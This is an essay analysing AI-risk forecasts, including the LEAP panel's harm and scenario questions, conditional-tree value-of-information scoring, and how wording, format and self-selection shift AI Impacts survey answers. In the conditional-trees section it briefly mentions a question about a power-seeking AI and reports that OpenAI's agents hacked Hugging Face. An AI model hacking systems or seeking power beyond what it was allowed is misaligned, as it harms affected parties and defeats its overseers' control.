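A forecast about a government's decision combines a forecast about danger with one about politics. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 90% chance that a release will be dangerous enough to justify a restriction by 2030. She expects a government to impose one in 55% of those cases and in 5% of the others, so her forecast for a restriction is 50% (0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.05). A second expert puts the chance of danger at only 50%, but expects a restriction in 90% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the others. His forecast is also 50% (0.5 × 0.9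 + 0.5 × 0.1). The organisers can't see that the two experts disagree about the danger unless they ask about it separately.

The phrase "initial public release" may also become harder to apply. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but limit access to its most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers at first. If a government had blocked the later expansion of that access, a resolver would have had to decide whether the initial release was already over.

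### A panel votes

Some outcomes have no official authority to declare them, so the Forecasting Research Institute uses LEAP's members as judges. The first report on the survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), includes three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. Forecasters predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose "rapid".

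The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, originally presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised two objections. The first was that the announcement left out the words "best matching", which matter because a world can be closer to the rapid scenario than to the other two without containing everything that scenario describes.

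Bouchard's second objection was that the experts had predicted a share of votes, which isn't a probability. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure of it. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

The share of votes an expert expects an option to get can differ greatly from the chance that it comes first. Suppose an expert expects, on average, 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". If the expert is sure the panel will be unanimous but not which option it will choose, the chance of a "rapid" verdict is also 23%. If the expert is certain that the vote will split 23% rapid, 28% slow and 49% moderate, the chance is zero. The chance can also be much higher than 23%, because with three options "rapid" can come first with just over a third of the votes.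 An expert who expects it to get either that share or no votes could put its chance of coming first at almost 69% (23 ÷ 33.3).

One of the report's authors accepted the first objection but defended presenting the results as probabilities. The author argued that asking about the panel's judgement gives the question an answer that organisers can reward forecasters for predicting, and that the method relies on the wisdom of crowds. Another critic, titotal, also took up the second objection, and by early December 2025 the institute had changed the report and the announcement. Both now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

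LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) avoids this problem because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

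The median expert gave the event an 80% chance and, if it happens, expected it by 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Because these years assume the event happens, the experts' forecasts imply only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). Their conditional forecasts reach 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057 or 2058. These overall estimates are approximate because they combine medians from different answers.

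A vote is quick to count, but panellists may disagree about what they are voting on. Bouchard thought even the slow scenario described very advanced AI, since it includes systems that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. The author who replied said other people thought the slow scenario had already happened in 2025. If panellists still read it so differently in 2030, the vote will partly measure their interpretation of the text. The AGI definition is more exact, but nobody is likely to test a system in every occupation, so many panellists will have to vote on a general impression.

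Panellists' earlier forecasts may also influence their verdict. Someone who confidently predicted rapid progress has a reason to see it in 2030, and someone who is unsure may vote for whatever colleagues seem to believe. Panellists will at least have seen the systems of 2030 when they vote, whereas reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting other people's forecasts. The institute could reduce these biases by having people who made no forecasts judge the outcome, and by publishing their reasons alongside the vote count.

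## Deadlines and scenarios

LEAP's panellists mostly forecast and only occasionally act as judges. In early summer 2026, they gave probabilities for AI harm by several dates and under different assumptions about AI progress. People often quote these probabilities without the dates and assumptions, which can change what they mean.

### The panel

For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited computer scientists (mostly highly cited researchers and researchers who wrote top-rated conference papers), economists, staff of AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes. Invited experts could also recommend colleagues. Over the first three rounds, 339 experts completed at least one survey. The largest group was the policy researchers, with 119, and the smallest was the economists, with 68. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public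 answered the same questions.

Each monthly survey has five or six questions, with background information and past figures where they exist. For an event, panellists give a probability. For a quantity, they usually give the values they think the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. They also write down their reasons. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90 minutes. The institute pays experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year, and gives prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations.

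In the first wave, 28% of the experts who took part had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI catastrophe is common, compared with 14% of those on the institute's original list. Eight percent of participants worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of the list.

The institute corrects for such differences with a standard polling method called raking. Everyone starts with the same weight. To match the list's share of people with ties to effective altruism, the institute would multiply their weights by 0.5 (14 ÷ 28) and everyone else's by about 1.19 (86 ÷ 72). It would then adjust the weights for age, which slightly disturbs the first match, then for gender, and so on. It repeats these steps until the sample is close to the target on every characteristic. In the first three waves, weighting barely changed the main results.

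The institute uses raking to weight the public sample to the US population's age, gender, race and ethnicity, household income, education and party. Most of these respondents had already taken part in demanding studies for the institute, some lasting weeks. The institute then recruited extra Republicans over 50 and people whose education ended with high school, because it had too few of both. Raking can correct the share of older Republicans in the sample without making those respondents typical of the group. People who volunteer for weeks of forecasting may think about AI more than other people do. The institute doesn't weight the superforecasters.

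In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first wave about how much AI will affect society by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These averages include only people who answered both times, so new members don't explain the rise.

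### A harm event by 2050

Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included the question of whether a harm event (50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) would occur by the end of 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

The superforecasters gave the highest figure, even though nine of the 11 sceptics in the adversarial collaboration were superforecasters. The two questions are about very different events, so someone can think that an accident with 50 deaths is likely in the next quarter of a century and still consider extinction almost impossible.

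The institute also asked when such an event would happen if it did happen. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and even odds that it would come by 2035. Like the panel's dates for AGI, these odds assume that the event happens, so they have to be multiplied by its probability:

P(event by 2035) = P(event by 2050) × P(by 2035, given an event by 2050) = 0.62 × 0.5 = 31%.

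The same calculation gives about 16% by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25). For the superforecasters, it gives 35% by 2035 and about 18% by 2031.

The calculation assumes that the condition was an event by 2050. The institute's summary gives no deadline for the event, so some panellists may have included events after 2050. For them, the right multiplier would be the chance that such an event ever happens, which could be anywhere from 62% to 100%. Their probability for 2035 could then be as high as 50%.

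There is also a problem with multiplying two medians, because they may come from different people. Suppose the panel has three members:

| | Event by 2050 | By 2035, if it happens by 2050 | Event by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Second expert | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Third expert | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Median | 60% | 50% | 16% |

The medians of the first two columns multiply to 30%, but the median of the experts' own answers for 2035 is 16%. The product would be correct if the experts who thought the event more likely also expected it sooner, because the same expert would then be the median in every column. That pattern is plausible for AI harm, so 31% is a reasonable estimate. The institute could calculate the real median by multiplying each expert's two answers and taking the median of the products.

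Discussing another survey, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* warns that the phrase "the median expert thinks" can describe a forecast for a year that nobody was asked about directly. It also recommends reporting at least two points on the curve instead of a single year with a 50% chance. For LEAP's harm event, 16% by 2031 and 62% by 2050 would be a better summary than 2035 alone.

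### From a deadline to a yearly rate

The chance that something has happened by a given date is a cumulative probability, and it can only rise as the date moves later. A yearly rate makes it easier to see whether forecasters expect the danger to grow. If the chance of a first event is the same number *r* every year, the chance of at least one event in *t* years is

1 − (1 − r)^t.

A constant yearly rate of 3.9% gives a 62% chance over the 24.5 years from the middle of 2026 to the end of 2050. The table compares this constant rate with the experts' answers and with a yearly chance that starts at about 1% and grows by a tenth each year. Dates in the table refer to the end of the year.

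| | By 2031 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' medians, multiplied | 16% | 31% | 62% |
| Constant 3.9% a year | 20% | 31% | 62% |
| About 1% a year, growing by a tenth annually | 7% | 14% | 62% |

The experts' answers are close to those for a constant rate. A constant rate puts more than half of the first events in the first half of the period, because each year there are fewer possible futures in which the first event is still to come. So the forecast of even odds by 2035, about three years before the middle of the period, doesn't necessarily mean that the experts expect most of the danger early.

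A roughly constant rate is still a strange forecast for a technology that most panellists expect to become more capable and more widely used. Perhaps they expect safety measures to improve at about the same pace. The pattern could also come from a preference for round dates such as 2035, or from combining the forecasts of people with very different views. Two quartiles and a total aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

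The groups also differ more in their yearly rates than in their cumulative probabilities. The superforecasters' 70% is twice the public's 35%, but reaching 70% requires a constant rate of about 4.8% a year and reaching 35% requires only 1.7%, so the superforecasters' rate is nearly three times as high. Cumulative probabilities get closer together as they approach 100%, so with a deadline of 2150 the two groups might seem to agree.

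### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

The institute asked for forecasts of the larger catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, under different scenarios for AI in 2030. In the Wave 9 summary, AI is just a capable assistant under "slow" progress, and it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks under "rapid" progress. The first wave described these scenarios and a "moderate" one at length, and the table shortens those descriptions.

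| By the end of 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems | makes rapid improvements to existing technology, with human assistants | does years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software work | about half of the jobs that take a person eight hours | almost all jobs of up to five days | no human freelancer does better |
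| Driving | no car can drive everywhere a person can | cars can drive everywhere a person can | also off-road, and 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | load a dishwasher slowly, with occasional help | do it as fast as most people, in any US home | work in any home in the world and also fix the plumbing |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how much people use it. An ability counts if some system has it, performs about as reliably as a professional, and costs no more in computing than the professional's pay for the same time. Hospitals and armies could therefore still be using very little AI in the rapid scenario. Forecasters estimating the chance of a catastrophe in that scenario have to guess how much people would use these abilities, and their guesses may differ.

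Each scenario also combines abilities that could develop at different speeds. If AI could do any software job by 2030 but household robots were still slow, the world would match the "rapid" scenario on software and the "slow" one on robots. Such a world might be nearly as dangerous as the fully rapid one if the danger comes mainly from hacking or the design of pathogens. The forecasts for the two extreme scenarios don't show what the panel thinks about this mixed case.

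There is also no scenario in which progress nearly stops. Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) argues that this could lead respondents to expect more progress, and that the slow scenario should have described stagnation or modest gains. In a later comment, Bouchard pointed out that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable household robot until the middle of 2032. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse, and that this question wasn't meant to cover extreme possibilities. The reply is reasonable, but the panel's forecast for slow progress still isn't an estimate of the risk if AI stopped improving today.

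### What the panel expects in each scenario

These are the median expert's probabilities for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Ratio | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Difference in percentage points | 0.92 | 4 | 8 |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is correct for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the risk in the rapid scenario is 12.5 times as high. The 2030 ratio isn't very reliable, because it depends on a median of 0.08%, or one chance in 1,250, and people find it hard to distinguish such small probabilities. If that median had been 0.2%, the ratio for 2030 would also have been five.

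In both scenarios, the experts expect the yearly risk to fall after 2050. With rapid progress, it is about 0.2% until 2050 and 0.1% after that. With slow progress, it is about 0.05% between 2030 and 2050, and less than half of that before 2030 and after 2050. Half of the century's risk therefore comes before 2050 in either scenario.

Even with rapid progress, the 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 is far below the 62% chance of a harm event. Most of that 62% must therefore come from disasters that kill far fewer people than a catastrophe would.

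The institute used the same scenarios for two other kinds of harm. The first was a decline in democracy among the world's ten largest economies. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, currently classifies two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Without assuming any scenario, the median expert and the median superforecaster expected that number to be about the same in 2040. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the ten would be authoritarian, and a 5% chance that five or more would be. Those who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI would improve the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

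The second was the loss from cybercrime reported to the FBI. For 2031, the median forecast was $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, which is 52% more. The experts also gave a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid scenario. Both medians imply slower growth than between 2022 and 2025, when losses grew by about 27% a year. The slow forecast implies growth of about 14% a year and the rapid forecast about 22%. If losses kept growing at 27%, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031.

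### Combining the scenarios

Someone who wants a single number for the risk has to weight each scenario by its probability:

P(harm) = sum of P(scenario) × P(harm given scenario).

The scenarios must cover every possibility without overlapping. LEAP's three do, if each possible future belongs to the scenario that matches it best. Suppose a forecaster gives slow progress a 30% chance, moderate 50% and rapid 20%, and accepts the experts' risks of 2% and 10% by 2100 for the two extremes. The institute's summary has no figure for moderate progress, so suppose the forecaster chooses 4%. The total is then

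0.3 × 2% + 0.5 × 4% + 0.2 × 10% = 4.6%.

The total risk has to be between the lowest and highest risks of the individual scenarios. A person who accepts all three risks but gives a total of 10% would have to be certain that progress will be rapid.

Good weights are harder to find. The experts' average answer of 23% for "rapid" in the first wave can't serve as one, because it is a predicted share of panel votes. In the forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal gives the example of someone who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. This person expects most panellists to recognise rapid progress if it happens, but also expects some to vote for it if it doesn't, and so predicts an average share of 35%. If there were just two scenarios, with a risk of 10% under rapid progress and 2% otherwise, a weight of 23% would give a total risk of 3.8%, while a weight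 of 35% would give 4.8%, which is about a quarter higher.

At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to answering as if the question asked for the probability of rapid progress. The answers may therefore mix predicted votes with probabilities. titotal suggests asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding separate questions about the panel's votes, which the organisers can score.

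METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, that did ask for a probability. The event was a threefold acceleration, by 2029, in the growth of "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more computing power. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The event differs from LEAP's rapid scenario, but the gap between the two forecasts gives an idea of how much such disagreements matter. If both groups thought that fast progress carried a 10% risk and anything else 2%, their overall risk estimates would be 3.6% and 2.6%.

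So a disagreement of this size about speed would account for only one percentage point of risk. The two camps in the adversarial collaboration were about 20 points apart. That question had a different definition of catastrophe, but a disagreement about speed still could not explain such a large gap unless the camps also disagreed about how dangerous fast progress would be.

There is a little evidence that LEAP's panellists expect AI to improve too slowly. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. One measurement is weak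 evidence, but a reader who gives it more weight than the panel did would assign rapid progress a higher probability.

### The gap between scenarios and the effect of speed

The experts put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. The difference isn't an estimate of how much slowing AI down would reduce the risk, because the experts were forecasting what would happen in a world with slow progress, whatever the reason for it, and such a world might differ from the rapid one in other ways.

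Suppose there is a 50% chance that the great powers will race each other to build advanced AI, and that progress has an 80% chance of being rapid with a race and a 20% chance without one. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 11% with a race and 1% without, regardless of how fast progress is. A race then occurs in 80% of rapid scenarios, so their average risk is 9% (0.8 × 11% + 0.2 × 1%). It occurs in 20% of slow scenarios, so their average risk is 3%. The risk is three times as high in rapid scenarios, but a government that slowed progress without ending the race would not reduce the risk.

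The bias can also go the other way. If a frightening accident led governments to restrict AI, progress would be slow because AI had turned out to be dangerous. The slow scenario would then include some of the more dangerous worlds, and the gap in risk between the scenarios would be smaller than the true effect of speed.

The cybercrime forecasts are a hint that panellists did treat the scenarios as information about the world. For 2026, the median expert predicted losses of $25 billion with slow progress and $31 billion with rapid progress. Almost half of 2026 was over when the survey closed, and the scenarios describe AI in 2030. Faster progress in the second half of the year might increase the losses, but hardly by a quarter. The panellists more likely reasoned that if AI is going to be extremely capable by 2030, it must already be more useful to criminals than it seems.

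The slow scenario also only lasts until 2030. Since most of LEAP's experts expect AGI before 2100, many of them probably expect a world with slow progress now to have extremely capable AI later in the century. For them, the gap between 2% and 10% partly reflects a delay. Optimistic and pessimistic panellists agreed that a delay might help because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

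The institute claims only that the scenarios let it "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress. The organisers could get closer to the effect of a policy by specifying why progress was slow. A treaty, a shortage of chips and a failure of current methods might all produce the same technology in 2030, but panellists could reasonably give them different risks. The scenarios in the Delphi study, *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, are closer to policy choices because they contrast "business as usual" with pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

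### Conditional trees

A forecast for 2100 is more useful if people know which earlier events should change it. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues tested a method for finding such events, called conditional trees. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change this number substantially and that had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases assuming another event had happened first. Arranged by date, the events form a tree. One branch might start with a serious incident by 2030, continue with AI systems that seek power by 2050, and end with a probability of extinction.

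The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if the event happened and if it didn't.

The study ranked the questions by value of information, the amount by which a forecaster expects the answer to change their belief. A simple version, for an early event *C* and a distant outcome *U*, is

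value of information = P(C) × |P(U given C) − P(U)| + P(not C) × |P(U given not C) − P(U)|.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1%, and considers three invented events that might happen by 2030:

- An AI error blacks out a large country and kills thousands of people. The forecaster gives this a 10% chance. If it happened, their estimate for extinction would rise to 1.9%, and otherwise it would fall to 0.9%. The value of information is 0.18 percentage points (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1).
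- An AI system takes control of a nuclear arsenal. This would raise the estimate to 50%, but it has only one chance in 10,000, so the value is about 0.01 points.
- An AI company's revenue passes a certain amount. The chance is 50%, but the estimate would change only to 1.01% or 0.99%, so the value is again 0.01 points.

The blackout question is about 18 times as informative as either of the others, because the event is reasonably likely and would change the forecaster's mind. This formula includes the likelihood of the early event, unlike the evidence ratio that Karger and colleagues proposed.

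In such an example, the forecaster's estimates if the event happens and if it doesn't, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average out to the current estimate (0.1 × 1.9% + 0.9 × 0.9% = 1%). A forecaster who expects learning the outcome to raise their estimate on average should raise it now.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two platforms. They expressed each score as a percentage of the maximum possible value of information. These were the five best questions of each kind:

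| From the interviews | Score | From the platforms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffective | 6.34% | Success in aligning AI more capable than humans | 0.28% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, movement or rights | 3.55% | A long-standing bet on the Turing test | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Emulation of a human brain | 0.23% |
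| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | 1.59% | AI equal to human intelligence | 0.14% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were 11 times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

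Of the questions from the interviews, 20% were about concrete harm from AI, compared with only 7% of the platforms' questions, which were more often about the speed of AI progress. In this small sample, the superforecasters found questions about concrete harm the most informative. The experts also valued these questions, but they cared more than the superforecasters did about whether developers had managed to align AI with human intentions.

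The ninefold result is less impressive than it sounds, because the comparison is with questions that nobody had designed to be informative about extinction. Platforms choose questions that interest people, and many popular ones matter for their own sake. The scores came from only eight superforecasters, who were all fairly sceptical about AI risk and answered many of the questions very quickly. Even the best question scored only about 6% of the maximum. The method is also expensive, and the authors suggest shorter interviews that each produce one or two questions.

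Some of the questions would also be hard to resolve. The question about a power-seeking AI resolves yes only if its developers try to disable or destroy it, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it does something like hacking or acquiring resources. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but whoever resolves the question would have to decide whether containing them counted as disabling an AI, and find out how much it cost.

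The scores also depend on what the forecasters said they would think later. People may predict their own reactions badly, especially to events as frightening as a mass killing by AI. The paper proposes checking this from 2030, when the first questions resolve, by asking the forecasters for new estimates and comparing them with the ones they predicted.

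## Expert surveys and the effect of wording

LEAP asks a few hundred experts new questions every month. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys large numbers of AI researchers every few years. It randomly assigns groups of them different versions of some questions, which also lets it test how definitions affect the answers. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the wording.

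AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated a 2016 survey with almost identical questions and drew responses from 738 researchers. The next round, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had recently published at one of six leading conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reports the 2023 results. A journal version with the same title, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (October 2025), covers both the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

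### Four versions of the question

Almost everyone in the 2023 survey answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

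Each person also received one of three questions about extinction. The basic version was about the chance that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The loss-of-control version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The hundred-year version added "within the next 100 years" to the end of the basic one. None of the three versions defined "disempowerment".

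| Version | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, basic | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, hundred years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The loss-of-control answers are too high to be consistent with the basic ones. If people go extinct because they can't control AI, AI advances caused the extinction, so the basic version covers that case. It also covers others, such as a dictator who uses perfectly obedient AI to disempower everyone else. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, yet its mean estimate was 3.2 percentage points higher. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, which is about 2.7 standard errors. The smaller 2022 survey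 had a gap in the same direction.

Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent. But the groups' combined answers showed something like the conjunction fallacy, the common mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than a general one that includes it. Mentioning loss of control may have helped respondents imagine how a catastrophe could happen. Some may also have misread the question and estimated how likely extinction would be if people had already lost control.

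The medians make this effect look larger than it is. The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%. Many people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once that share passes one half. The doubled median is therefore weak evidence that researchers consider loss of control twice as dangerous as AI in general.

The time limit made surprisingly little difference. With the limit, the mean was 1.8 percentage points lower, which could be due to chance, and the median was the same. Taken literally, the two means imply that almost nine-tenths of the risk falls within the next century. Researchers may really believe this, or they may have had roughly that period in mind even when the question didn't specify it.

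The "extremely bad" question is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. Its category should be at least as broad as extinction, and the question assumes that HLMI exists, which should raise the risk. But the mean answer was only 9%, while largely the same people averaged 14% to 19% on the extinction questions. Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent, which is true of the medians but not the means.

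The answer format may explain the difference. Dividing 100% among five outcomes reminds people of the alternatives. It also discourages the common habit of writing 50% when one has no idea, because that would leave only 50% for the other four outcomes. The extinction questions ask for a single number, so 50% is an easier answer to give. A few such answers would raise the mean and hardly affect the median, which fits the results.

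The choice of question also affects the apparent trend. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and many prominent researchers signed public warnings about AI. The mean for an "extremely bad" outcome nevertheless fell by more than a third, from 14% to 9%, while the mean for the basic extinction question barely changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%. The extinction questions are weaker evidence about the trend, because only 149 people answered the basic version in 2022.

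Comparisons with other teams' surveys are harder still. A 2019 survey of researchers from two of the same conferences found a median of 2% for an "extremely bad" outcome, but AI Impacts notes that the survey's organisers had changed many questions, including the definition of HLMI. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, 36% agreed it was "plausible" that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This result can't be converted into a probability, because one person may call a 1% chance plausible and another may require 30%.

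### Tasks, jobs and dates

Wording had an even larger effect on when researchers expected very capable AI. In 2023, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which the survey calls HLMI. A separate group estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

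Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are 69 years apart, but they mention several possible reasons. Before respondents gave a date for all occupations, they were asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's work may make full automation seem further away. Respondents also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption when they answered the HLMI question, but not when they answered the question about occupations.

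Respondents given the same definition predicted different dates depending on how the question was asked. Half estimated how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half estimated the probability that it would exist after 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such effects are usually 10 to 15 years.

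These effects matter for questions about harm by 2100, because a forecaster who expects dangerous AI in 2047 leaves more than 50 years for harm to occur before the deadline, while one who expects it in 2116 puts it after the deadline. If an organiser asks about jobs before catastrophe by 2100, the order alone could lower the estimated risk.

### From 5% to one in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute's report on the XPT describes a much larger effect in a test on members of the public with college degrees. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% when they gave it as a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they gave it as odds after seeing the odds of some unlikely events. The first estimate is 750,000 times the second, consistent with the gap of "nearly six orders of magnitude" that Grace and colleagues describe. With a world population of 8 billion, 5%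 corresponds to 400 million expected deaths from extinction and 1 in 15 million to about 530.

One likely cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, even an irrelevant one. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Someone who has just read the odds of a few rare accidents may similarly start from one in several million and adjust too little.

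Percentages make very small probabilities hard to tell apart. On a scale from 0 to 100, everything below 1 in 100 falls between 0 and 1, so one in a thousand and one in a billion look almost the same. Someone who thinks extinction is barely possible will probably choose 1%, because 0% would mean that it can't happen. If their real belief was 1 in 15 million, that answer overstates it by a factor of 150,000, but few people would write 0.0000067%. Odds avoid this problem because "1 in 1,000" and "1 in 1,000,000" are equally easy to write, but that also makes it easy for a careless respondent to add three zeros.

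The test changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show that the lower answer is more accurate. The examples may have corrected respondents' poor sense of scale, or they may have suggested that AI belongs with other extremely rare dangers, which is itself in dispute. The safest conclusion is that most of these respondents had no settled probability in mind before they saw the question.

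Experts can also encounter anchors. The XPT's background material on AI included seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%, which may partly reflect that list. But the superforecasters saw the same material and their median was 0.38%, so an anchor doesn't determine the answer.

Grace and colleagues think AI researchers may be somewhat protected from the effect seen in the public test because they work with numbers. They also point out that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, whereas the effect in the public test would suggest lower ones. This is weak evidence, because someone can think about AI for years without comparing its risk with the odds of an asteroid strike. The AI Impacts surveys varied the wording of the extinction question but not the answer format. Giving half the researchers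 an odds format, without examples, would be an easy way to test whether the format affects their answers.

### Who answers

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 18,459 working email addresses, and 15% of the recipients responded, compared with 17% in 2022. Grace and colleagues consider this response rate normal for a large survey of specialists, but the views of the other 85% or so are unknown. If worried researchers are more likely to reply, the results will exaggerate the field's concern.

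The organisers took several steps to reduce bias from who chose to take part. Their emails described the topic only as the future of AI progress, although they linked to earlier surveys where recipients could have found out more. The organisers offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, after a pilot in which people who were offered money replied much more often than those who weren't. Payment helps because it attracts people who don't care about the subject. Few people skipped questions once they had started, so most of the possible bias comes from the decision to take part.

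They also compared 369 respondents with 589 people who hadn't replied, using public information. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply. The shortage of industry researchers probably doesn't change the main result, since industry and academia had the same median of 5% for extinction. But public profiles don't show how worried people are about AI, so the comparison can't rule out the most important bias, which is that worry affected who replied.

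Only about 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people, which is indirect evidence that committed activists didn't dominate the survey. The median probability given for extinction was 9% among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the risk may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more, but a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

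It is possible to estimate how much a difference in response rates would matter. In the basic version, 47% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. Suppose such people were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. If their true share of the field is *w*, then

2w ÷ (2w + 1 − w) = 0.47,

which gives *w* = 31%. So even a strong bias of this kind would leave nearly a third of researchers with an estimate of at least 10%. The median would fall, though, and could easily be below 5%.

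Self-selection can have a far larger effect when people choose to come to an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard University began, the audience gave a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted form of the basic question. This was about three times the AI researchers' mean. The audience's interest in the subject probably explains much of the difference, but the organisers had also changed the wording, and the audience answered more than two years after the researchers.

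They had also replaced free answers with ranges, and the median fell in the 40% to 60% range. If the other ranges were equally wide, the lowest was 0% to 20%, with a midpoint of 10%. Someone who put the risk at one in a million would then have counted as 10% in the average.

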